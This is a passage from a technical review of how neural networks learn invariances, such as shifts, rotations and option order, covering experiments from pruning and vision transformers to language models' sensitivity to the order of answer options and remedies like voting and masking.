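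Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, deleted weights instead of penalising them. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on almost 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, without augmentation. They then removed the 30% of weights closest to zero in each layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. Thirteen rounds leave about 1% of the weights. Accuracy on the 1,000 categories rose from under 9% to over 12%, which is low for ImageNet but far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

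The connections that survived pruning were local, and the most connected units resembled the edge and colour detectors of convolutional networks. Similar detectors appeared in several places. Exact weight sharing could not appear, because pruning some weights does not make the others equal.

When Pellegrini and Biroli trained on only 2% of the photographs, pruning no longer improved accuracy and the surviving connections looked random. They also merged the 1,000 categories into ten groups, either by meaning, such as dogs or devices, or arbitrarily. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups, and pruning left local filters. With the same photographs in arbitrary groups, it reached 13%, close to guessing, and pruning left no local structure. In this experiment, image statistics alone were therefore not enough to produce local filters, and the network also needed a task it could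 learn rather than memorise.

### Vision transformers and neighbouring patches

A vision transformer shares weights across all the patches of an image, but its design doesn't specify which patches are neighbours. Its only information about location comes from positional encodings, a learned vector for each place in the image. These vectors start out random, but after training on ImageNet, neighbouring places have similar vectors.

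Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved that gradient descent can produce such a grouping in a simplified model. The attention weight between two patches depends only on their positions. The input patches belong to fixed groups that are not given to the model. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains a feature multiplied by the label, 1 or −1. Patches in other groups occasionally contain the feature with a random sign.

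Suppose there are four groups of four patches and the label is 1. The group with the signal adds up to 4, and the others might add up to −2, −2 and −1. The total over the whole image is then −1, which has the wrong sign. Cubing each group's total before adding gives 64 − 8 − 8 − 1 = 47, which has the right sign, but the model can do this only if it has learned which patches belong together. In training, the model first learns the feature. Attention between patches of the same group then grows faster than attention between groups, because the patches in the signal group all match the label. Eventually each patch attends most strongly to its own group. The proof requires a number of examples polynomial in the size of the input, and once the groups are learned, a new task with the same layout needs far fewer examples.

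A network can learn groups of patches that are not neighbours. Jelassi and colleagues cut every image in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, into square patches and rearranged them in the same scrambled order. A vision transformer's accuracy did not change, but two convolutional networks did much worse when the patches were small. Although the transformer's positional encodings looked disordered, undoing the scrambling revealed local patterns, which showed that it had learned which patches belonged together in the scrambled images.

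Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has found the structure. Jelassi and colleagues also trained a one-layer vision transformer on patches of independent Gaussian noise, with labels from a small convolutional network. Its test error was low, but its positional encodings did not match the groups that determined the labels. The network in Ingrosso and Goldt's Gaussian control also solved its task without convolution-like structure. For their main dataset, Jelassi and colleagues proved that a transformer can classify almost perfectly while attending to the wrong patches, so high accuracy there doesn't require the correct grouping, which arises from training.

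### Why the training loss cannot choose an invariance

Researchers can train a network to learn which transformations to ignore, instead of waiting for convolution-like weights to appear. Treating the range of shifts as another parameter for gradient descent to adjust fails, because an unrestricted network can represent every function that an invariant one can. Invariance therefore can't lower the smallest achievable training loss. If the labels are noisy, the unrestricted network can reach a lower loss by fitting the noise.

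Suppose the training set contains the six strings with two 1s from the sixteen binary strings of length four, and the label is whether the 1s are neighbours on the ring. The answer is yes for 0011, 0110, 1100 and 1001, and no for 0101 and 1010. A shift-invariant learner and one that assumes no invariance can both fit all six labels, so they can reach the same training loss. A symmetric learner must give all six strings the same answer, so it gets at most four right. Training loss can therefore rule out a wrong invariance, but it doesn't favour a correct one over no invariance.

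One solution is to compare candidate augmentations on held-out examples. AutoAugment, by Ekin Cubuk and colleagues, does this with a search that requires a great deal of computation.

### Learning the range of a transformation

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed Augerino, a method that needs much less computation. It averages the network's predictions over randomly transformed copies of the input. For horizontal shifts, each copy moves by θu, where u is a random number between −1 and 1 and θ is the largest possible shift. Interpolation between pixels makes the copies change smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can adjust θ together with the weights. Augerino learns ranges for vertical shifts, rotations, stretching in two directions and shearing in the same way.

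Benton and colleagues break the tie in the training loss by subtracting a small multiple of θ² from it, which rewards wider ranges. As long as wider transformations do not change the true labels, the loss is nearly flat and even a weak reward increases θ. Once they begin to change labels, the loss rises steeply and θ stops growing.

Most of the tests of Augerino concern rotations. In one, the network had to identify a video-game character and classify it as upright or upside down, with tilts of up to 45 degrees from either position. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees whether its starting range was too wide or too narrow. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, the range shrank almost to zero.

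On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.6% without augmentation, 92.6% with a commonly used fixed augmentation, and 93.8% with Augerino averaging over four copies. With a single copy, Augerino reached 92.2%, slightly less than the fixed augmentation, so its gain over hand-chosen transformations depended on the averaging.

Augerino's reward for wide ranges is a rule of thumb. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) found that on partly rotated digits the result depended on the size of the reward. Augerino also fails if we describe the range by its reciprocal, because the reward then narrows the range instead of widening it.

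### Scoring an invariance by marginal likelihood

Immer and colleagues replace the reward with the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model with randomly drawn weights would produce the training labels before any training. In the example with six strings, a learner that picks at random among all yes-or-no functions produces the six correct labels with probability 1/64. One that picks among the shift-invariant functions has only two orbits to label, so its probability is 1/4. One limited to symmetric functions has probability 0. The marginal likelihood therefore selects shift invariance without held-out data. It favours the most restricted model that still fits, because such a model spreads its probability over fewer labellings.

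For a neural network, this probability is an integral over all possible weights, which is too hard to compute. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation,

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D, w_*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(\frac{H}{2\pi}\right),$$

where D is the training data, w<sub>*</sub> the trained weights, and H the curvature at w<sub>*</sub> of the negative of the first term. The first term measures how well the network fits, including a penalty on large weights. For a single weight with curvature h, the second term is the logarithm of √(2π/h), roughly the width of the range of values that fit the data. A model that fits only with finely tuned weights has a narrow range and a lower score. Gradient descent can raise the score by changing the ranges of the transformations, and Immer and colleagues simplified H further to make this practical for deep networks.

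They tested the method on images that they had randomly shifted:

| Data and network | No learned invariance | Augerino | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted MNIST, fully connected | 94.2% | 94.5% | 97.3% |
| Shifted CIFAR-10, ResNet | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Original CIFAR-10, ResNet | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |

On modified MNIST digits, the method recovered the type and approximate extent of the transformations Immer and colleagues had applied. It also learned some shift invariance on the original digits. On CIFAR-10, it sometimes mistakenly learned shifts when the images varied in size. Immer and colleagues suspect this happened because the method adjusts horizontal and vertical stretching separately, whereas the images were scaled in both directions at once. The computation increases in proportion to the number of transformed copies.

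### Learning the transformations themselves

Augerino and the marginal-likelihood method learn the extent of each transformation in a list that a person has written. Van der Linden, García-Castellanos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning symmetries via weight-sharing with doubly stochastic tensors*, instead learn the pattern of weight sharing. A layer has one list of base weights, such as (1,2,0,0,0,0), and a matrix for each output that rearranges the list to give that output's weights. If the matrices are the six cyclic shifts, the layer is a convolution, while other permutations give other sharing patterns.

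Gradient descent can't move in small steps from one permutation to another, so the method allows mixtures of permutations. Every matrix must have non-negative entries, and each row and column must add up to 1. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, such a matrix is a weighted average of permutations. For example, an equal mixture of leaving the list in place and shifting it one place to the right turns the base weights into (0.5, 1.5, 1, 0, 0, 0). The network learns the matrices and the base weights together, on the task itself. An earlier method by Allan Zhou, Tom Knowles and Chelsea Finn (2020) learned unrestricted sharing patterns through meta-learning, which trains across many related tasks.

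When the data had strong symmetries, the matrices of van der Linden and colleagues converged to those of an ordinary group convolution. When the symmetries held only partly, the method did better than networks with the full symmetry built in. But this flexibility requires large matrices. Covering all 784 shifts of a 28 by 28 image would take about 482 million entries, compared with 614,656 weights in a fully connected layer between two images of that size.

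*LieAugmenter* (2025) learns continuous symmetries through augmentation, like Augerino, but doesn't start from a fixed list. While training the predictor, it looks for generators, the infinitesimal steps that produce a whole family of transformations when repeated, just as tiny turns add up to any rotation. It assumes the transformations form a connected group of matrices, which excludes permutations, since no path of small steps leads from one ordering to another. Soleymani and colleagues list other recent approaches for finite groups and for symmetries in a network's internal representations. Their own discovery method comes with a proof but needs a known larger group to search.

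### Learning how transformations combine

A network can also learn how the transformations in a group combine. For example, on a ring of twelve positions, a shift by 9 places followed by a shift by 5 is a shift by 2, as on a clock face. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that receives the names of two transformations and has to output the name of their combination. The network has no built-in knowledge of the group, since each name is an arbitrary symbol with its own weights.

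They prove that, in the limit of small training steps and with probability one over the random start, each hidden unit specialises. For cyclic shifts, its weights become a single wave around the ring, usually the one that was strongest at the start. For groups in which the order of two transformations matters, such as permutations, each unit settles on one irreducible representation, a matrix-valued function that is the counterpart of a wave.

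The waves are useful because adding angles is the same as combining shifts. With one full wave around the ring, a shift by 9 places corresponds to 270 degrees and a shift by 5 to 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 places. Each unit adds the two wave values and squares the result. The square contains the product of two cosines, and

$$2\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \cos(\alpha+\beta) + \cos(\alpha-\beta),$$

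so the sum of the angles appears in its output. Training also lines up the output wave with the two input waves. The unwanted terms cancel across many units with different starting angles, and the correct combination gets the highest score.

He et al. prove that gradient descent can find the structure of a group without being given it. The weights it finds are waves over the whole ring, like those in Ingrosso and Goldt's Gaussian control, rather than local filters. They trained on the complete table, which has 144 pairs for the ring of twelve, so the theorem doesn't establish how many examples the network needs or whether it would get unseen pairs right.

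## Does an invariance learned on some classes carry over to others?

A network trained on cats and dogs in every part of an image will usually recognise new cats and dogs wherever they appear. It may not have learned a general rule about shifts, though, since it saw both classes at every position. For a stricter test, researchers train a network on some classes in every position or pose and on others in only a few, then test it on the missing combinations. A network with built-in invariance to the transformation passes automatically. Networks that have to learn the invariance have passed some versions of this test and failed others.

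### Learning an object in one place

Training data can matter more than design for a convolutional network's invariance to shifts. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) trained small networks either on 50,000 centred MNIST digits or on four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits, which also makes 50,000 images. Kauderer-Abrams then shifted test digits by up to 10 pixels and measured how far each network's output moved, relative to the typical distance between the outputs for two different digits. The networks trained on shifted copies were all much less sensitive to shifts. One with a single convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted copies, was less sensitive than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. But every network contained a fully connected layer, and the pooling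 covered only two-by-two windows, so none of the designs had built-in invariance. The shifted training set also included every digit class, so the experiment didn't test whether invariance learned on some classes carries over to others.

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks to classify objects shown at a single location. They shrank each image to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it at the middle of the left edge of a black 224 by 224 pixel canvas. The images came from five collections of ten classes each, including handwritten digits, clothes and three-dimensional objects. Every network reached at least 95% accuracy on its training images at this location. They then tested each network on the same images at random locations, so that errors came from the change of location and not from unfamiliar examples.

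Most convolutional networks that started from random weights failed. AlexNet and VGG16, two older designs that end in fully connected layers, did no better than chance. With global pooling added, VGG16 reached 98%. ResNet-50 has global pooling but still did poorly, and its accuracy across the canvas formed the checkerboard pattern that strides produce. DenseNet-121, in which later layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones, was the only network to do well on most of the collections, for reasons that remain unclear. Zhang's blurring improved the results only slightly.

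Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy at new locations for every network and every collection. When VGG16 was tested on 26 classes of handwritten letters, pretraining raised its accuracy across the canvas from 5%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, to 84%. Biscione and Bowers suspected that random cropping during ImageNet training had moved the objects around. They tested this by pretraining networks on simple images at random places on the canvas instead. After VGG16 had learned letters everywhere, it learned digits at one location and then recognised them all over the canvas with 96.8% accuracy, so the invariance had carried over to classes that were absent from pretraining.

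Further training can reduce the gain. Biscione and Bowers trained networks to recognise three-dimensional objects from the ShapeNet collection at every location with at least 95% accuracy, then trained them on the same objects at only one location. Accuracy across the whole canvas fell to 79.56%. Pretraining on simple images also helped less when the new images were more complex.

These networks might have lost their invariance or never had a general one. To find out, Biscione and Bowers compared activations in the second-to-last layer with the score

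$$I = \frac{T-U}{1-U},$$

where T is the average similarity between the activations for two copies of an image at different places, and U is the average similarity for two different images. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.5, the score is 0.8. Without the correction for U, a network that responds almost identically to every image would count as invariant. The score was below 0.2 for almost all untrained networks and averaged 0.83 on new collections after pretraining with shifted images. It fell again after training at one location. The networks had therefore acquired a general invariance and then partly overwritten it, an effect known as catastrophic interference.

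### Classes that move and classes that stay put

In the pretraining experiments, the networks learned about shifts before they were trained on the new classes. Training on everything at once gave a very different result. Biscione and Bowers trained VGG16 on some letters placed all over the canvas and on the remaining letters placed only in the upper right quarter. The network never recognised the remaining letters outside that quarter, whether 1, 10, 20 or 25 letters had appeared all over the canvas. It could not recognise a Z in the lower left even after training on the other 25 letters in every position.

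Filling the whole canvas with training examples also wasn't enough. When each of nine areas had its own two letters, the network recognised each letter only in its own area. Leaving an area empty did less harm than filling it with other classes. After training on letters everywhere except the upper right, the network still recognised some letters there, and it was perfectly invariant for E and Z. It failed there when other letters had filled that quarter during training.

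A likely explanation is that position became a clue to the class. For each training example, gradient descent raises the score of the correct class and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. An A in the lower left therefore lowers the score of Z for images in that area, and no Z appears there to raise it. The rule "there is no Z in the lower left" fits the training data perfectly, so the training loss does not favour invariance over it. But after pretraining, all the new classes appeared in the same place, so position could not help to tell them apart. Biscione and Bowers did not test this explanation.

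### Common and rare classes

Many real datasets contain only a few examples of some classes. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network applies invariances learned from common classes to rare ones. They took Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest classes, about twenty of them, had 5 each. They then randomly transformed each image once, by rotating it, changing the brightness of its background, or thickening or thinning its strokes. None of these transformations is a shift, but each applies to all classes in the same way.

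Like Santos-Escriche and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues measured invariance by comparing a network's class probabilities for an image and for a transformed copy. The discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class j for the original image and $q_j$ the probability for the copy. If a network with two classes goes from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, it is 0.23.

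For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 datasets with different classes as the largest. Sampling the rare classes more often late in training helped but did not remove the trend, since repeating the same five images adds no new rotations of them. In a control experiment, all classes had the same number of original images, and the large classes differed only in having more transformed copies. The trend was the same, so invariance on a class depended on how many transformed images of that class were in the training data.

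Their remedy, generative invariance transfer, trains a second network on the whole dataset to turn an image into plausible variants of itself. This network doesn't receive the class labels, which encourages it to apply what it learns from common classes to rare ones. The classifier then trains on both the real images and generated variants. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes. The baseline already samples rare classes more often and uses a loss function designed for unequal class sizes.

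| Dataset | Baseline | Generated variants | True transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 54.1% | 58.9% | 54.5% |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 50.4% | 56.8% | 60.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.3% | 81.4% | |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 78.8% | |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 44.4% | |
| TinyImageNet | 20.5% | 22.0% | |

The last column shows the results when Zhou and colleagues augmented the data with the transformation they had used to make the dataset. For background brightness, the generated variants did better than this augmentation, perhaps because the generator had also learned natural variation in handwriting. The method did not help on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species, and it could lower accuracy on large classes unless Zhou and colleagues applied it only to small ones. They did not try it on rotations, because they knew of no generator of this type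 that had learned to rotate images.

### Leaving out one pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether rotation invariance carries over from some digits to another. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained networks on all the resulting images except those of one digit in one pose, such as upright 5s.

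A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the combinations in the training set, but much worse on the upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, although some networks generalise suddenly long after they have fitted their training data. Using more angles, spaced more closely, did help, and with enough of them all three networks succeeded.

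To explain this, Perin and Deny used the limit of very wide networks, in which training amounts to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. They reduced the problem to one image from each of two classes, A and B, each shown in n poses. The label is 1 for A and −1 for B, and one pose of A is missing from training. We can arrange the 2n images around a ring in the order A, B, A, B and so on.

The kernel of a wide fully connected network depends only on the lengths and inner product of the two images it compares. Rotating both images by the same angle changes neither (apart from small effects of the pixel grid), so the similarity between two poses of A depends only on the angle between them. If the poses of B lie exactly halfway between those of A, the similarity of any two images depends only on how many places apart they are on the ring. The matrix K of all similarities is then circulant, meaning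 each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

Multiplying by K is therefore a convolution, so it scales each wave around the ring separately, as in Ingrosso and Goldt's analysis. K multiplies the wave with k cycles by a factor $\lambda_k$. The correct labels, which alternate between 1 and −1, form the fastest possible wave, with n cycles.

Kernel regression chooses the missing value so that the complete list of values y makes $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ as small as possible. Each wave in y adds to this total in proportion to $1/\lambda_k$, so waves with a small factor are expensive. At the minimum, the entry of $K^{-1}y$ at the missing place is zero. Now write y as the correct labels minus an error ε at the missing place. The correct labels contribute $1/\lambda_n$ to that entry, and the error contributes −ε times the average of all the $1/\lambda_k$. Setting the sum to zero gives

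$$\varepsilon = \frac{1/\lambda_n}{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k 1/\lambda_k}.$$

The prediction for the missing image is 1 − ε, so its sign is wrong if ε is greater than 1.

Suppose each class has two poses, and every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its other pose and 0.2 to each image of the other class. The four factors are 1.9, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.5. The error is 0.67, and the prediction of 0.33 has the right sign. If we swap the 0.5 and the 0.2, so that images look more like the other class than like their own other pose, the prediction is −1.51, which has the wrong sign.

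### Class separation against spacing

The factor $\lambda_n$ is the sum of an image's similarities to its own class minus the sum of its similarities to the other class, which in the example is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. As the classes move apart, $\lambda_n$ grows and the error falls. The average in the denominator depends on how closely the poses are spaced. If neighbouring poses are almost identical, the factors for waves of intermediate frequency are close to zero, so the average of their inverses is very large and the error is small.

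Perin and Deny illustrate both effects with two parallel rings of points, one for each class. For rings of radius 1 and a similarity of $e^{-d^2}$ between points at distance d, the formula gives these errors:

| Distance between the rings | 4 points per ring | 8 points per ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

With rings 0.5 apart, the learner gives the wrong answer with four points per class and the right one with eight. In both cases it fills the gap from nearby points and has not learned the rotation. B's complete set of poses affects the result only through its similarity to the images of A, so B keeping its label in every pose gives no separate help with A.

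Real digits don't meet all the assumptions, because the poses of a 4 do not lie halfway between those of a 7. Perin and Deny averaged the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant, a step they could not justify in advance. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error closely over many pairs of digits with eight rotations, for networks with one and five hidden layers. It also agreed qualitatively with ordinary finite-width networks. For the digit images, $\lambda_n$ rose roughly in proportion to the squared distance between the centres of the two orbits.

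The calculation can be extended to ten classes with 13 images each by averaging over pairs of images. The predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained fully connected network both rose gradually with the number of angles, without a sudden jump that might have indicated that a network had learned the symmetry as a whole.

### When the architecture already has the symmetry

The same formula gives an error of zero for a network that is invariant by design. If global pooling makes a convolutional network ignore shifts, all shifted copies of A have similarity 1 to one another and similarity a to every copy of B. With two positions per class, each row of K is (1, a, 1, a) or (a, 1, a, 1), so the factors are 2 + 2a, 0, 2 − 2a and 0. The zeros make the average of the inverses infinite, so the error is zero as long as a is less than 1, meaning that the network can distinguish the classes.

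Perin and Deny confirmed this on digits shifted horizontally with wrap-around. A convolutional network with global pooling and no stride had zero error, up to rounding. When they replaced the pooling with a fully connected layer, the matrix was still circulant but generally had no zero factors, and the network did not generalise well to the missing positions.

Global pooling also gave very low errors for rotated digits, although it doesn't guarantee invariance to rotation. The formula was less accurate here. Perin and Deny speculate that small pieces of an image still resemble one another after a rotation. A version with non-overlapping filters failed on some pairs of digits.

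### Why pretraining can succeed where joint training fails

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. Biscione and Bowers' results are compatible with this conclusion because their networks were pretrained. In the theory, the architecture fixes the similarities between inputs before training starts. The rise in the invariance score from below 0.2 to 0.83 shows that pretraining on moving objects changes these similarities, which approximates the exact invariance that global pooling gives. In the example with two poses, raising the similarity between poses of the same class from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the error from 0.67 to 0.06.

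Learned features alone are not enough, however. VGG16 learned features when it trained on 25 moving letters and one stationary letter, but it still failed to carry the invariance over to the stationary one. In that experiment, as in Perin and Deny's, other classes appeared during training under the transformations that the restricted class lacked. A network can therefore carry an invariance over to a new class if it learns the invariance first, and lose it if later training makes position informative or overwrites the weights responsible. Perin and Deny's theory covers only fixed kernels, so they leave open whether networks that learn features could pass their test in other settings.

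The form of the input also matters. In a point cloud, a shift adds the same amounts to the coordinates of every point instead of moving values along a grid. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained small networks on point clouds of ten kinds of object, with shifted copies of every class, and then tested them on larger shifts. The accuracy of Deep Sets fell almost to that of random guessing. A transformer without position information was slightly more accurate than PointNet, and its class probabilities changed much less.

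In the trained transformer, all points in a cloud often attended mostly to a single landmark point. The attention output also tended to point in the opposite direction to the vectors it was added to, which suggests that the network subtracts the landmark. Subtracting a landmark removes a shift of any size. For example, subtracting the first number from every number in (2,5,5) gives (0,3,3), and so does doing the same to (12,15,15), which is the first list shifted by 10. A simplified version of the network could no longer be both accurate and invariant when Santos-Escriche and colleagues removed the connections that add each layer's input to its output.

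A fully connected network for images has no such shortcut, because a shift moves every pixel value to an input with different weights. Subtracting a landmark works the same way for every class, so it might carry over to a class that appeared in only one place during training. The experiment did not test this, because every class had shifted copies.

### Large vision models

Models trained on huge collections of images have seen common objects in many positions and poses, so rare shapes are the harder test. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on pairs of images of characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. The second image was a rotated or shrunken copy of either the first image or a different one, and the model had to say whether the two matched. Guessing would score 50%.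 They did not test shifts.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated photographs | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Rotated sketches of objects | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Rotated printed Latin letters | 74.3% | 89.3% |
| Rotated characters from 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Shrunken printed Latin letters | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Shrunken characters from 50 scripts | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The results for size fit the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. Both models matched shrunken Latin letters almost perfectly but made many mistakes on the less familiar scripts, even though they matched identical copies of those characters at least 96% of the time. Some of these mistakes may come from detail lost when a character shrinks to a tenth of its size.

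The evidence on rotation is less clear. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failures to a reliance on familiar content, but GPT-5.2 did no better on printed Latin letters than on the 50 scripts. They also rotated the photographs and sketches by quarter turns but the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Adding two labelled examples to the prompt raised the share of rotated Malayalam characters that GPT-5.2 recognised from 34% to 85%, with only slightly more false matches, so part of its failure came from how it handled the question rather than from what it could perceive. The same examples slightly lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's share, from 38% to 34%.

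## Do language models learn when order does not matter?

Self-attention without position information can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", because both contain the same words. Language models get information about order in two ways. A position encoding makes the match between a query and a key depend on the positions of their tokens (words or pieces of words). A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next token.

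A causal mask reveals the order of the input even without a position encoding. In the earlier example, where each number serves as its own query, key and value, swapping the numbers in the list (0,1) only swapped the two outputs. With a causal mask, the first element attends only to itself, so (0,1) gives (0, 0.73) and (1,0) gives (1, 0.5). *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues that the mask alone is enough to reconstruct the complete order of the input.

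Nothing in a language model's architecture distinguishes four answer options, whose order is arbitrary, from the four steps of a recipe, so the model has to learn from text which reorderings leave the answer unchanged.

### The first measurements

Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models were sensitive to the order of worked examples in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reordered the answer options in five benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 84.3% on everyday-knowledge questions with the options in their original order. Using the correct answers to choose the worst order for each question lowered its score to 71.7%, and choosing the best order raised it to 94.6%. On university algebra, it scored 57% with the original order, 27% with the worst and 80% with the best.

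These ranges are wide partly because a question counts as wrong if the model misses it in even one order. Many of the affected questions had two nearly equally good options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that when a model is uncertain between its top choices, their position determines which one it picks.

Order also affected reasoning. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote logic puzzles from rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", and presented each puzzle with its rules in five different orders. The table gives the share of correct proofs for 200 puzzles that required twelve rules.

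| Model | Rules in the order of the proof | Four other orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0–84.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 57.5–74.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0–0.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared, and often invented a missing fact when the next rule did not yet apply. Chen and colleagues also rearranged the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, which lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. They had searched for arrangements that made a model fail, so this drop overstates the effect of a typical reordering.

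### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models are less sensitive to order, but it can still change their answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models in May 2026 on questions from 12 datasets, using six orders for each question. Its flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once.

| Model | Answer options | Text passages | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images mixed |
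|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% |
| Mean of 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% |

More capable models changed their answers less often when the order changed, with a rank correlation of about −0.95. Reordering worked examples for school mathematics had no reliable effect, nor did reordering descriptions of software tools when the request made clear which tool to use.

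Some of these flips have nothing to do with order, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run. Paruchuri and colleagues checked this by sending identical prompts six times to two Gemini models, at the setting meant to remove randomness. On questions about medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 3% of questions when the prompt was identical and on 10% when the images were reordered. Gemini-Flash 3 changed its answer on 10% and 14%, so most of its flips could have been noise.

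The flip rate also rises with the number of orders tested. If a model gives its usual answer in 95% of orders, independently each time, the flip rate is about 14% with three orders, 26% with six and 71% with 24. Figures from studies that used different numbers of orders are therefore not comparable.

When the order changes, accuracy varies much less than individual answers do, because some answers become wrong while others become right. In 26 of Paruchuri and colleagues' comparisons, average accuracy was 62.9% with one order, and would have been 58.0% with the worst of the six orders and 67.4% with the best.

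Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four smaller models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, under every cyclic rotation of the answer options. GPT-4.1 mini scored 81.8% and changed its answer on 20% of questions, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.1% and changed its answer on 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate wherever the correct option stood, yet it changed its answer on 23% of questions, so the effect of position must have differed from question to question.

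Option order has a small effect on the accuracy of an even newer model. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher in all four comparisons when the options were in their original order than it did on average when they were shuffled. One possible reason is that the original order appeared in its training data.

### Voting over orders

The simplest remedy is to run the model on several orders and take the most common answer. Voting over all orders makes any model exactly invariant, provided the rule for breaking ties ignores order, but it takes as many runs as Janossy pooling over complete lists. Four options require 24 runs, and ten documents require millions.

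Hanna and Feng used only the four rotations of four options, which guarantees invariance to rotations but not to other permutations. The 24 possible orders fall into six orbits under rotation, and the votes from two orbits can differ.

Egressy and Stühmer tested full voting on Gemma 2B, a small language model that they had trained further on school science questions. Without voting, it averaged 55.2% across all orders, but it answered only 23.7% of questions correctly in every order. Full voting raised both figures to 58.9%. Paruchuri and colleagues found that voting over three orders raised Gemini's accuracy by 1.9 points, while voting over six raised it by only 1.1. Voting removes the dependence on order but can't supply knowledge the model lacks, as with the kernels whose predictions Mei and colleagues averaged after training.

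### Hiding the order from the network

A second remedy changes the position encoding and the mask so that the network has no information about the order of the listed items. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, applied this to existing models without further training. If a question occupies positions 0 to 5, every option starts at position 6, and the text after the options continues from where the longest option ends. The order of words within each option is preserved. The mask stops tokens in one option from attending to tokens in another, but the text after the options can attend to all of them.

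The numbering and the mask have to be used together. Suppose the items are "Paris is great" and "London is awful". Both have the same position numbers, so if every token could attend to every other, the network could not determine which city was great. The mask prevents this by blocking attention between items.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the two sources of order, position numbers and the attention mask, separately and together. They made LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads text and images, compute attention as if the answer options always stood in one fixed order. The unmodified model gave the same answer in all 24 orders on 49% of 75 questions. Applying the fixed order only to the position numbers lowered this share to 20%, and applying it only to the mask lowered it to 27%, but applying it to both raised it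 to 96%.

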